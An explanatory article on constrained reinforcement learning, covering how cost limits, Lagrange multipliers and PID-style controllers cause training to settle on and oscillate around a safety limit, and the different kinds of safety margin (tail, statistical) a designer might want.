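# Rewarding a safety margin in constrained reinforcement learning

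## How constrained reinforcement learning sets a safety limit

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures something the designer wants little of, such as collisions or speeding. The designer sets a limit on the cost, and the agent should earn as much reward as it can within that limit.

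Constrained reinforcement learning counts collisions separately from reward because simply subtracting a fixed fine for each collision may not make an agent safe. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of a set of test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. With a constraint, the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it. The research paper behind the announcement, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), adds that nobody can check before training which fine will produce which level of safety. A fine that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and one that is too large may keep the agent from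 learning anything.

### The constrained Markov decision process

At each time step t, the agent observes the state of the environment, s_t, and takes an action, a_t. It receives a reward R(s_t, a_t) and incurs a cost C(s_t, a_t). The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each possible action in each state. In the work described below, the policy is a neural network, and training means changing the network's parameters. One run from start to finish is called an episode.

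The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting a little less. Since both the environment and the policy involve chance, the quantity to maximise is the expected return,

J_R(π) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ],

where γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. The expected cost J_C(π) has the same form, with C in place of R. A constrained Markov decision process is then the problem

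maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A human picks the cost limit, d. The policies whose expected cost is exactly d form the boundary. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit, though Ray and colleagues combine every kind of unsafe event into a single cost.

Theoretical papers tend to use the discounted sum of costs, while the benchmark results below use undiscounted totals per episode. For example, with γ = 0.99, an agent that incurs a cost of 0.025 on every step has a discounted total of about 2.5 but an undiscounted total of 25 over 1,000 steps.

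### What an average limit permits

In Ray and colleagues' experiments, the cost is 1 on any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and d = 25. The agent may therefore touch things it should avoid on 2.5 percent of steps, on average. The safety constraint limits contact with hazards but doesn't prohibit it, and readers who assume a prohibition will misread most of the results in this field. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to OpenAI's environments, kept the limit of 25. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) also used it, on all three of its single-agent benchmark suites.

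The limit also applies to expected cost, so single episodes can exceed it by a lot. Suppose an agent avoids hazards in nine episodes and spends 250 steps of the tenth inside one. Its average cost is 25 per episode, which meets the limit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls this a soft constraint. A hard constraint sets the limit at the lowest cost any episode can have, commonly zero, so no episode can fall below the limit to offset one that exceeds it.

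Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that an expected total does not distinguish rare severe events from frequent mild ones, and they propose a measure of how many unsafe steps occur in a row. Other methods cap the probability that an episode's cost passes some threshold, cap the average cost over the worst few percent of episodes, or set a separate limit for each state. The expected total remains the usual choice, so "margin" ordinarily means the limit d minus the policy's expected cost. A policy with an expected cost of 20 has a margin of 5 under a limit of 25, but that margin alone does not guarantee that its next episode will stay within the limit.

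### A numerical example

A toy problem makes the rest easier to follow. Describe each policy by its expected cost c alone, and suppose that the reward available at that cost is

R(c) = 4c − 0.04c².

Reward rises with cost at first, as it would for a robot that saves time by cutting through hazards, but each further unit of cost adds less reward. The slope is 4 − 0.08c. Without a limit, the agent raises its cost until the slope reaches zero, at c = 50, and earns 100. With a limit of d = 25, the slope is positive at every permitted cost, so the best permitted policy has a cost of exactly 25 and earns 75, which is a quarter less reward at half the cost.

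### The Lagrangian and the shadow price

The most common way to train under a limit is to turn the limit into a price. The Lagrangian is the objective

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price per unit of cost. For a given λ, the agent maximises L. In the toy problem it then settles where the slope of the reward equals the price, at c = 50 − 12.5λ:

| Price λ | Expected cost c | Reward R(c) |
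|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 37.5 | 93.75 |
| 2 | 25 | 75 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 43.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Only λ = 2 puts the agent on the limit. This value, λ*, is the shadow price, the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the limit loosens. Raising the limit to 26 raises the best permitted reward by 1.96, to 76.96, and the gain per unit approaches 2 as the increase gets smaller. A limit of 60 would not bind, so the agent would stay at 50 and the shadow price would be zero.

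The table also shows that guessing a fixed penalty can give poor results. A penalty of 1 produces a policy 50 percent over the limit, and a penalty of 4 produces a robot that does nothing.

In a real task nobody knows R(c), so the algorithm has to search for λ* while the agent learns. It measures the cost of the current policy and moves λ in proportion to the excess:

λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (J_C − d)).

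The multiplier λ rises when cost is above the limit and falls when cost is below it. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes λ as a learned penalty coefficient. The search for the right λ has some theoretical support. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that the penalized problem has no duality gap, so with the right λ its optimal value equals that of the constrained problem. But λ responds only to cost that the agent has already incurred, and this lag helps explain why cost swings around the limit during training.

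When the agent's cost is below the limit, J_C − d is negative, so the Lagrangian credits the agent for its margin as long as λ is positive. But the update then lowers λ, so the credit shrinks for as long as the agent stays below the limit. The process settles with the agent at the limit, and if the agent kept a lasting margin, λ would fall to zero.

### How the policy itself changes

Most of the methods in this field build on Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which needs two ideas first.

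The advantage of an action measures how much better it is than what the policy would do on average. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) the expected return if the agent takes action a and then follows the policy. The advantage is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). If it is positive, training should make the action more likely. Cost has its own advantage function, which is positive when an action leads to more cost than usual. A Lagrangian method therefore favours actions for which the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage is high.

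A trust region keeps each update small, because the advantages come from the old policy's data and are reliable only for policies that resemble it. Trust Region Policy Optimization, PPO's predecessor, keeps the new policy within a set KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) of the old one. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) added the cost limit to that step, so that in theory every update both improves the return and satisfies the constraint. In practice the step relies on approximations. Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, tested the method across 18 environments, and their results contradict the earlier paper on whether it satisfies the constraint. The method removed only about 40 percent of the violation that unconstrained PPO produced, while PPO with a Lagrange multiplier removed about 97 percent.

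PPO gets much of the effect of a trust region with less computation. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) uses the ratio r of the new policy's probability for an action to the old policy's. For a sampled action with advantage A, the objective is the smaller of r × A and clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A, where "clip" keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the value in Ji and colleagues' experiments, the objective for an action with positive advantage stops growing once the new policy makes the action 1.2 times as likely as before. For an action with negative advantage, it stops growing once the action is 0.8 times as likely.

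*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes a PPO iteration as running the current policy to collect a batch of experience, estimating the advantages, and then optimising the clipped objective on that batch. Ji and colleagues used batches of 20,000 steps. With 1,000-step episodes, that is twenty episodes per batch, so the algorithm uses an average of twenty noisy totals to determine whether the policy is above or below the limit.

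### The benchmark tasks

Three families of simulated tasks supply most of the evidence on these methods.

In the velocity tasks, a robot earns reward for moving forward fast and incurs a cost of 1 on each step that it exceeds a speed cap. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) lists caps of 2.6222 for the four-legged Ant and 1.4119 for the Humanoid. Reward and cost both depend on speed, so these tasks most closely resemble the toy problem. Ji and colleagues found that unconstrained PPO on the HalfCheetah robot earned a reward of about 7,014 and exceeded the cap on 933 steps per episode. Adding a Lagrange multiplier reduced the reward to 3,025 and the cost to zero. Across all the velocity tasks, the multiplier cut cost by 98 percent and reward by 45 percent.

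In the navigation tasks, a robot moves among obstacles. The simplest robot, Point, has one control for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards, while Car has two separately driven wheels that it must coordinate. In the Goal task, the robot earns reward for getting closer to a target and a bonus for reaching it, after which the target moves. Hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through, at a cost of 1 per step. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation for the *Goal* task lists eight hazards and one vase that carries no cost at level 1, and ten hazards and ten vases at level 2. In the Button task, the robot must press the right button while avoiding the wrong ones and moving obstacles, and in Push it must move a box.

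The layout changes randomly every episode, and Ji and colleagues connect this randomness with the larger oscillations they saw in navigation. The limit is also harder to meet in these tasks. On the level 1 Goal task with the Point robot, unconstrained PPO had a reward of 26.3 and a cost of 48.2. PPO with a multiplier had a reward of 12.5, and its cost of 37.6 was still well over the limit. The trust-region version with a multiplier had a reward of 19.0 and a cost of 22.9.

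Circle and run tasks make up the third family. In Circle, the agent earns reward for moving quickly along a circular track and incurs cost whenever it goes past a line that cuts off the side of the circle. The best permitted path runs along that line, so an optimal agent stays close to the physical edge of the safe area as well as to its cost limit. In Run, the robot starts with a random heading and has to cross to the opposite side of the map. Hazra and colleagues use a related suite, Bullet Safety Gym, which includes tasks where agents move in circles near boundaries or gather objects.

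### Charging for crossing, or paying for staying inside

The standard way of scoring these tasks does not directly reward a final policy for a margin. Ray and colleagues measure its constraint violation by max(0, J_C − d), which is zero whether the policy's cost is 24 or 5. They separately measure the average cost over the whole of training, but they defend the use of a threshold. They argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. If they are right, a margin wastes reward. In the toy problem, moving from c = 25 to c = 20 would lower the reward from 75 to 64 with no meaningful gain in safety.

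The argument seems sound for a policy whose cost is known and fixed. It is weaker for a policy that is still changing, because the algorithm estimates its cost from only a few episodes. Hazra and colleagues object that most penalty methods act only after a violation and give the policy no reason to stay within the limit beforehand. Their algorithm, IP3O, adds a reward for staying within the limit to the training objective.

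## Why training settles on the limit and swings across it

A reward for staying inside the limit works against the ordinary reward, because the best policy the limit permits normally has a cost right at the limit. During training, the usual update of the Lagrange multiplier pushes the cost above the limit and then back below it, often several times.

### Why the best permitted policy has no margin

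*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) calls a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best permitted policy. Every tempting policy breaks the limit, because no permitted policy can earn more than the best permitted one. In the toy problem, where the limit is 25 and the best permitted reward is 75, the tempting policies are those with a cost between 25 and 75.

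If even one tempting policy exists, the best permitted policy must use up the whole limit. Liu and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose the best permitted policy has a cost c* that is below the limit d, and take any tempting policy, with a cost c′ above d. Before each episode, toss a weighted coin. Follow the tempting policy with probability

α = (d − c*) / (c′ − c*),

and otherwise follow the supposedly best policy. The expected cost of this mixture is αc′ + (1 − α)c*, which works out to exactly d, so the limit permits it. Its expected reward is a weighted average of the two policies' rewards. Since the tempting policy earns more, the average is higher than the reward of the supposedly best policy, which therefore wasn't the best.

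For example, suppose somebody believes that the best permitted policy in the toy problem has a cost of 20 and a reward of 64. A policy with a cost of 50 earns 100. Following it in one episode out of six gives an expected cost of 25 and an expected reward of 70. (A single policy with a cost of 25 earns 75, so the mixture isn't the best use of the spare cost, but it is good enough to refute the claim.)

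The proof requires three conditions. First, a tempting policy has to exist, which means that the limit has to bind. Second, the limit has to apply to average cost, because one episode in six in the example has an expected cost of twice the limit, which a cap on every episode would forbid. Third, the policy has to use the result of the same coin toss for the whole episode. A policy whose only input is the current state can't do this, so Liu and colleagues add an input that records the result.

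They add that most environments don't need this extra input, because the achievable combinations of reward and cost form a connected set, so some ordinary policy has a cost of exactly d. This reasoning seems incomplete, because connectedness implies only that such a policy exists, not that it earns the most reward of any permitted policy. If the reward available to a particular neural network dipped near the limit and rose again beyond it, the best permitted policy could have a cost below d.

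Such dips look small in practice. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained PPO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, with ten runs for each. On six tasks, policies with a higher cost consistently earned higher returns. On the other two, Push and the Hopper velocity task, the return fell slightly over small stretches as cost rose, and they suspect that smoothing over noisy runs caused this.

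They also ran the ordinary multiplier update and recorded the average cost over the last 5 percent of training. With a limit of 25, the average was between 19.9 and 27.8 on all eight tasks, and slightly above the limit on four of them. With a limit of 400, which they used on the four velocity tasks, it was between 315 and 382. So the agents used most of the cost they were allowed under both limits.

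### How adding up violations makes the cost swing

Under the ordinary update, λ is a running total of how far the cost has been above the limit, minus how far it has been below. Control engineers call this integral control. Its weakness is that λ keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling. λ is therefore highest when the cost gets back to the limit. The high λ then pushes the cost below the limit, and λ comes down only after the agent has spent some time there.

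The toy problem shows how large the swings are. Let the cost move at a speed equal to the slope of the agent's objective, and let the multiplier follow its usual rule in continuous time:

dc/dt = R′(c) − λ

dλ/dt = K_I (c − 25), with λ ≥ 0.

K_I is the multiplier's step size, and the unit of time is arbitrary. Both quantities are at rest when c = 25 and λ = 2, the shadow price. Write y = c − 25 for the excess cost. Since R′(c) = 4 − 0.08c = 2 − 0.08y, the first equation becomes y′ = 2 − 0.08y − λ. Differentiating it once more and substituting K_I·y for the change in λ gives

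y″ + 0.08y′ + K_I·y = 0.

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. K_I is the stiffness of the spring and 0.08 is the friction.

Suppose training begins with λ = 0 and a cost below 25. The multiplier cannot go below zero, so it stays there until the cost reaches the limit. At that moment y = 0 and the cost is rising at a speed of 2. If K_I is above 0.0016, the solution from then on is

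y(t) = (2/ω) e^(−0.04t) sin(ωt), where ω = √(K_I − 0.0016).

For K_I = 0.01, ω is about 0.0917. The excess peaks where tan(ωt) = ω/0.04, which is at t ≈ 12.6, and its value there is 12.1. The cost therefore reaches 37.1, almost 50 percent over the limit. The other settings follow in the same way:

| K_I | First peak | Next low point | Second peak | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0016 | 43.4 | none | none | no cycle |
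| 0.01 | 37.1 | 21.9 | 25.8 | 69 |
| 0.04 | 32.6 | 21.0 | 27.1 | 32 |

A faster multiplier lowers the first peak but makes the swings shrink more slowly. The second overshoot is 6 percent as large as the first at K_I = 0.01 and 28 percent as large at K_I = 0.04. A slow enough multiplier prevents the swings, but the cost then climbs to 43.4 and stays above the limit for the rest of training.

Some violation is unavoidable under this rule, because λ starts at zero, has to reach 2, and rises only when cost exceeds the limit. Over the whole of training, the total excess above the limit minus the total shortfall below it must therefore equal 2/K_I, which is 200 for K_I = 0.01 and 50 for K_I = 0.04.

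The friction comes from the curvature of the reward. In the toy problem, each extra unit of cost adds 0.08 less reward than the one before. If every unit added the same reward, there would be no friction and the cost would swing forever.

The same behavior occurs outside reinforcement learning. Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization* (1988), derived the same kind of equation for neural networks in general and described it as a damped mass system. One of their test problems, recovering a code word from a noisy signal, had a linear objective and a nonlinear constraint, and its oscillations never died down. They also report that strengthening the constraint makes the oscillations faster and convergence slower. The toy problem reproduces the faster oscillations but not the slower convergence, because its swings shrink by the same factor e^(−0.04t) for every K_I above 0.0016.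 *Analog Circuits for Constrained Optimization* describes an electronic circuit built on the same equations, whose voltages oscillated around the constraint when the constraint forces were increased.

Stooke and colleagues recognised the pattern in reinforcement learning. They trained a simulated four-legged robot on a button-pressing task with a cost limit of 200, and the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. Integral control produces this lag because the running total of a wave peaks a quarter of a cycle after the wave does.

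### Proportional and derivative control

The remedy that Stooke and colleagues propose is the PID controller, a standard tool of control engineering named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. In simplified form, the multiplier becomes

λ = K_P × (current excess) + K_I × (accumulated excess) + K_D × (rate at which cost is rising),

with negative values of λ replaced by zero. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the ordinary update.

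The proportional term responds to the present rather than the past. As soon as the cost starts to fall, this part of the price falls with it. In the toy problem it adds directly to the friction:

y″ + (0.08 + K_P)y′ + K_I·y = 0.

With K_I = 0.01 and K_P = 0.2, the friction rises from 0.08 to 0.28. The cost peaks at 30.8 instead of 37.1, then falls back to the limit without crossing it.

The proportional term can't hold the cost at the limit by itself, because the term is zero there and the agent needs a multiplier of 2 to stay there. With K_P = 0.2 and no integral term, the cost would settle at 32.1, where the excess is large enough to maintain the multiplier. The integral term removes this permanent violation, but it still has to accumulate 200 units of excess to do so. The ordinary update at the same K_I accumulates 268 units above the limit and 68 below. In this example, the proportional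 term therefore halves the worst violation but reduces the total violation by only a quarter.

The derivative term acts earlier because it raises the penalty when the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit. Stooke and colleagues apply the term only to increases in cost, so it doesn't slow decreases. Adding K_D = 1 to the toy problem halves the speed at which the cost first crosses the limit, from 2 to 1, and lowers the peak slightly further, to 30.2.

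### What the controller did in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues tested these controllers with PPO on four Safety Gym tasks. The easiest was the level 1 Goal task with the Point robot and a limit of 25. The others were a Button task with the Car robot and a limit of 50, and two tasks with the four-legged Doggo robot, Button with a limit of 200 and Goal with a limit of 50. The team varied K_I from about 0.0001 to 0.1, combined each value with a K_P of 0, 0.25 or 1, and averaged four runs per setting.

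Their safety measure adds up the excess cost over all training iterations, Σ max(0, J_C − d). This suits the problem better than the cost of the final policy, because a run that swings far across the limit for most of training can still end on it. But like Ray and colleagues' measure for final policies, it scores a cost below the limit the same as a cost at the limit.

Without proportional control, raising K_I made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, broadly as in the toy problem, but the return also fell. With K_I = 0.1 on Doggo's Button task, the multiplier jumped between its extremes from one iteration to the next, so the agent alternated between pursuing reward and avoiding cost. With K_I = 0.001 and proportional control, the multiplier was fairly steady and the agent could learn from reward at every iteration. On Doggo's Goal task, proportional control reduced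 most oscillations to the level of the background noise for K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed high for K_I below 0.1. Proportional control also reduced cumulative violation on all four tasks over most of that range. Above 0.1, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference.

Derivative control removed the overshoot that remained on Doggo's Button task. In another experiment, the researchers raised the limit on the Point robot's task from 10 to 35 after 5 million steps. With derivative control, the cost rose more gradually towards the new limit and overshot it less.

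These good results explain why PID multipliers became a standard baseline, but the right gains depend on the units. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change the optimal policy, but it makes the shadow price ten times higher, and K_P, K_I and K_D all have to be ten times larger to produce the same training run. Stooke and colleagues partly solve this by rescaling the cost gradient to the same size as the reward gradient. Training curves were then nearly identical when they scaled the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10.

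### Noise, bias and coarse steps

The toy problem assumes that the algorithm knows the current cost exactly and adjusts the Lagrange multiplier continuously. In real training, the algorithm estimates the cost and adjusts the multiplier in discrete steps, and both add to the swings.

If the costs of single episodes have a standard deviation of 40, the average of a twenty-episode batch has a standard error of about 9. A policy exactly on a limit of 25 would then show an average above 34 in roughly one batch out of six, and the multiplier would rise even though the policy met the limit. A larger K_I passes more of this noise to the multiplier, which probably contributed to the lost return in the experiments above. Stooke and colleagues smooth the proportional and derivative terms over many iterations because of this noise.

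Some algorithms estimate cost with a critic, a neural network that predicts how much cost will follow from a state and action. If the critic is wrong, the multiplier can rise when there is no violation or fail to rise when there is one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) reports that the critic's bias was large enough to prevent the agent from learning safe policies, and that a known technique for reducing such bias didn't help. The researchers instead updated the multiplier from the real cost of each training episode, and found that this was stable if the learning rate was low enough.

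Step length matters too. Suppose the algorithm updates the toy problem's cost and multiplier in jumps of length h, computing both from their previous values. With each jump, the square of the swing's size changes by a factor of

1 − 0.08h + K_I·h².

The middle term is the friction, and the last term is an error from acting on old values. They cancel at h = 0.08/K_I, which is 8 for K_I = 0.01 but only 2 for K_I = 0.04. If h is larger, the swings grow until something like the floor at λ = 0 limits them. A fast multiplier therefore needs frequent updates, which leave less data for each cost estimate.

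An extreme case is a multiplier, λ, that jumps straight to its best response. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this response is "bang-bang", meaning that it switches between two extremes. For a fixed policy, the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so its minimum is at one end of the permitted range. If the cost is just under the limit, the best response is zero, and if it is just over, the best response is the largest λ allowed. Their method changes the objective so that the exact response no longer jumps.

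A tight limit and a very unsafe first policy can also overload the integral term, because the running total of violations grows quickly and takes a long time to come down. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the total with a weighted average of recent violations, which cannot grow beyond the largest of them. But if the cost settled on the limit, the average would decay to zero, and so would the Lagrange multiplier. The cost therefore has to settle somewhat above the limit to sustain the multiplier, as with proportional control alone.

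### Later attempts to stop the swings

The augmented Lagrangian changes the agent's objective rather than the multiplier, subtracting a penalty proportional to the square of the excess cost. Platt and Barr showed that this adds damping without moving the solution, since the penalty and its slope are both zero on the constraint. In their decoding problem, penalty strengths from 0.02 to 2 stopped the oscillations. In the toy problem, the penalty has the same effect as a proportional term. Stooke and colleagues note that the two differ in general, because the penalty's effect also depends on the constraint's curvature, which may work against the damping.

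The augmented Lagrangian has come back into use for problems that set a separate limit for each state. A neural network has to produce a different multiplier for every state in these problems, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this makes the oscillations worse. One reason is that the network generalises from hazards to the safe areas next to them and sets their multipliers too high as well. The paper's method adds the quadratic penalty because it responds immediately, while the multiplier network takes time to adjust.

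Theorists studying this problem distinguish the average iterate from the last one. If the policy and the multiplier circle around the solution, the average over all of training can converge to it while the current policy keeps swinging. That is little help to someone who wants to deploy the final policy. Spoor and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Dongsheng Ding and others, *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, which adds a regularising term to the Lagrangian to obtain guarantees about the last policy.

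A simple regulariser makes λ leak slowly towards zero. In the toy problem with K_I = 0.01, a leak of 2 percent of λ per unit of time raises the friction from 0.08 to 0.10, but it also moves the resting point from 25 to 28.4. The leak must therefore be very small, or the limit must be stricter to compensate.

Optimistic methods replace the current violation in the update with a forecast, twice the current violation minus the previous one. This forecast is the current violation plus its latest change. Over time, those changes add up to a proportional term with K_P equal to K_I. In the toy problem, with K_I = 0.01 and one update per unit of time, the friction would rise only from 0.08 to 0.09. A separately chosen K_P can add much more friction, which is an argument for tuning the two gains independently.

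*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the most elaborate controller so far, Active Disturbance Rejection Control (ADRC). ADRC treats all unknown effects, including noise and the changing policy, as one disturbance. A component called an observer estimates this disturbance from recent costs and the multiplier λ, and the controller adjusts λ to cancel it. The method also replaces the fixed target d with one that starts at the agent's current cost and descends smoothly to d, so the controller corrects a large violation gradually.

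Zhang and colleagues prove that PID control is a special case of their update. Conversely, if the target stays fixed at d, their update reduces to a PID controller whose gains depend on one another. Any advantage over a well-tuned PID controller must therefore come from the moving target and the automatic choice of gains. They derive a lower bound for the gains, and the algorithm estimates that bound during training.

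The improvement was large in some experiments and small in others. These are the shares of training spent in violation on a Goal task with a car-like robot, for four underlying algorithms:

| Algorithm | Ordinary multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| DDPG | 71% | 72% | 68% |
| TD3 | 75% | 73% | 71% |

In these tests, ADRC barely helped DDPG and TD3, which learn from stored past experience as well as new data, although it helped both on a Push task. PPO's results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points for ADRC and 25 for PID. In a separate PPO experiment on the Goal task, the full method violated the constraint for 33 percent of training, compared with 65 percent without the moving target and 79 percent with PID. The moving target therefore accounted for most of the gain over PID.

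It isn't clear that any of these controllers works reliably without tuning. The *Lagrangian Methods* documentation for OmniSafe, a software library for constrained reinforcement learning, warns that setting the initial multiplier or learning rate too high reduces reward, while setting either too low may allow violations. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID gains similar to those of Stooke and colleagues on a task with several constraints. Only a narrow range, around K_I = 0.001, kept the costs relatively stable near their limits. The constraints interfere with one another because each policy update affects all of them.

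In the broadest of these studies, which had 2,480 training runs, Spoor and colleagues compared a fixed multiplier, the ordinary update and a PID controller. No method was consistently best, and the ranking changed with the cost limit even within a task. Most surprisingly, the fixed multiplier missed the limit badly on some tasks, even though they had chosen it from their own sweep to match each limit. On the Circle task, its cost was 4.8 with a limit of 25. On the Ant velocity task with the same limit, its cost was 0.5 and its average return was below −2,600, compared with about 3,400 for the ordinary update.

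Their PID results provide less evidence about damping. They tested only one setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term, and they acknowledge that a broader search would be informative. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, which are at least 250 times larger even after allowing for their division of costs by ten. With K_P = 0.0001, an excess of 10 raises the multiplier by only 0.001, so the proportional term can have had very little effect. On the Goal task with a limit of 10, this controller finished with an average cost of 27.5, which looks more like the result of a multiplier that adjusted too slowly than a failure of PID control.

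### A damped controller still aims at the limit

Even a perfect controller of this kind would leave the policy without a margin, because it drives the difference between the cost and the limit d to zero. In the toy problem, a policy with a cost of 20 and an accumulated multiplier of 2 drifts back up towards the limit of 25 at a speed of 0.4. Adding proportional control with a gain of 0.2 lowers the multiplier to 1, because the cost is below the limit, and the policy returns at a speed of 1.4. The proportional term therefore prevents overshoot but also removes a margin faster. Derivative control slows the approach to the limit from below, but it has no effect once the cost stops rising.

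Better damping can still lower the average cost. On the Swimmer velocity task, Zhang and colleagues measured a final cost of 16.8 for PPO with ADRC and 22.4 with PID, at nearly the same reward. But their moving target ends at d, so the update gives the agent no incentive to stay below d, and the designer has no setting for the size of the gap between the cost and d.

A policy that settles at the limit will exceed it in some batches and some training runs. Spoor and colleagues found so much variation between runs that they asked whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they care about. In the toy problem, if the training limit were 20, an ordinary or PID multiplier would settle at a cost of 20, with a penalty of 2.4 per unit of cost, leaving a margin of 5 below the real limit.

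## What it means to be well inside a limit

Training with a stricter limit leaves a margin between the policy's expected cost and the actual limit. But somebody who asks for a safety margin may want something else, such as a guarantee about bad episodes, an allowance for measurement error, or a metre of clear ground between the robot and the hazard. A policy can have one of these without the others.

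### Unused expected cost

The margin in the earlier sections is d − J_C(π), the part of the limit that the policy leaves unused on average. Theorists call the largest such margin that any policy can achieve the Slater constant:

ζ = max over π of (d − J_C(π)).

In the toy problem ζ is 25, which the agent achieves by doing nothing. When costs cannot be negative, ζ is never larger than d, so a limit of zero allows no margin of this kind. A robot with a limit of zero can still keep its distance from a hazard, but its expected cost will not reflect that distance.

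### A tail margin

*WCSAC*, by Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), gives a small example in which the average cost is within the limit but most episodes exceed it. An agent acts twice per episode, and each time it can stay put at no cost or move at a cost of 1. The limit is 1.95. If the agent moves with probability 0.9 each time, its expected cost is 1.8, but it moves twice in 81 percent of episodes, and each of those episodes has a cost of 2.

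Their remedy is to limit the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average cost of the worst episodes. If C is the cost of an episode and α is the share of episodes that count as the worst, then

CVaR_α = E[ C | C is among the worst fraction α of outcomes ],

and the tail margin is d − CVaR_α. With α = 1 this is the ordinary margin. With α = 0.1 it measures how far the worst tenth of episodes stay under the limit on average, so a few of them can still exceed it.

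If costs follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, CVaR at α = 0.1 is about μ + 1.75σ. Suppose CVaR is limited to 25 and σ is 10. The mean must then be at most about 7.5, which in the toy problem reduces the reward from 75 to about 28. If the agent can reduce σ to 2, a mean of 21.5 is low enough and the reward is about 67. Unlike a limit on the mean, a limit on CVaR therefore gives the agent a reason to keep its costs consistent.

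Yang and colleagues built their method on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience. They tested it on a navigation task with one hazard and a limit of 15, using 300 test episodes per method from three training runs:

| Method | Mean cost | Mean cost of worst tenth | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC, limit on the mean | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
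| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The limit on the mean worked as intended, but the worst tenth of episodes had more than twice the cost of the worst tenth with no limit. Those 30 episodes had an average cost of 141.8 and made up 99 percent of the method's total, so the other 270 had almost no cost. There were only three training runs, so a single bad policy could explain this. The methods also differ in more than risk level, since WCSAC at α = 0.9, which is almost a limit on the mean, had a lower cost and a higher return than the method that limited the mean.

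WCSAC estimates the tail of the cost distribution by assuming a bell curve, and this estimate can be wrong. A follow-up paper, *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), introduces a game in which spies go on missions and leave traces, which are the cost. Spies who learn too little retire after five missions, so the cost distribution has two humps. The bell-curve version exceeded the cost limit at α = 0.1. A version that directly estimated the quantiles of the cost met the limit at every risk level, though it was more cautious than necessary at low α.

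Both versions adjust the Lagrange multiplier using the critic's estimate of the tail. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that if the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too low. Its method instead adjusts the multiplier using the CVaR of real episode costs. This removes the critic's bias but leaves little data, since the worst tenth of a twenty-episode batch is two episodes.

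### A statistical margin

In the earlier example of twenty-episode batches, where costs have a standard deviation of 40, a policy with a measured average of 20 could easily have a true expected cost above 25. A statistical margin allows for this by requiring that

measured average + z × (standard deviation / √n) ≤ d,

where n is the number of episodes and z sets the level of confidence. For 95 percent confidence, z is about 1.64. With twenty episodes, the measured average has to be 10.3 or lower. With 2,000 episodes, 23.5 is low enough. Unlike the other margins, this one should shrink as data accumulates, because it makes up for ignorance and not for danger.

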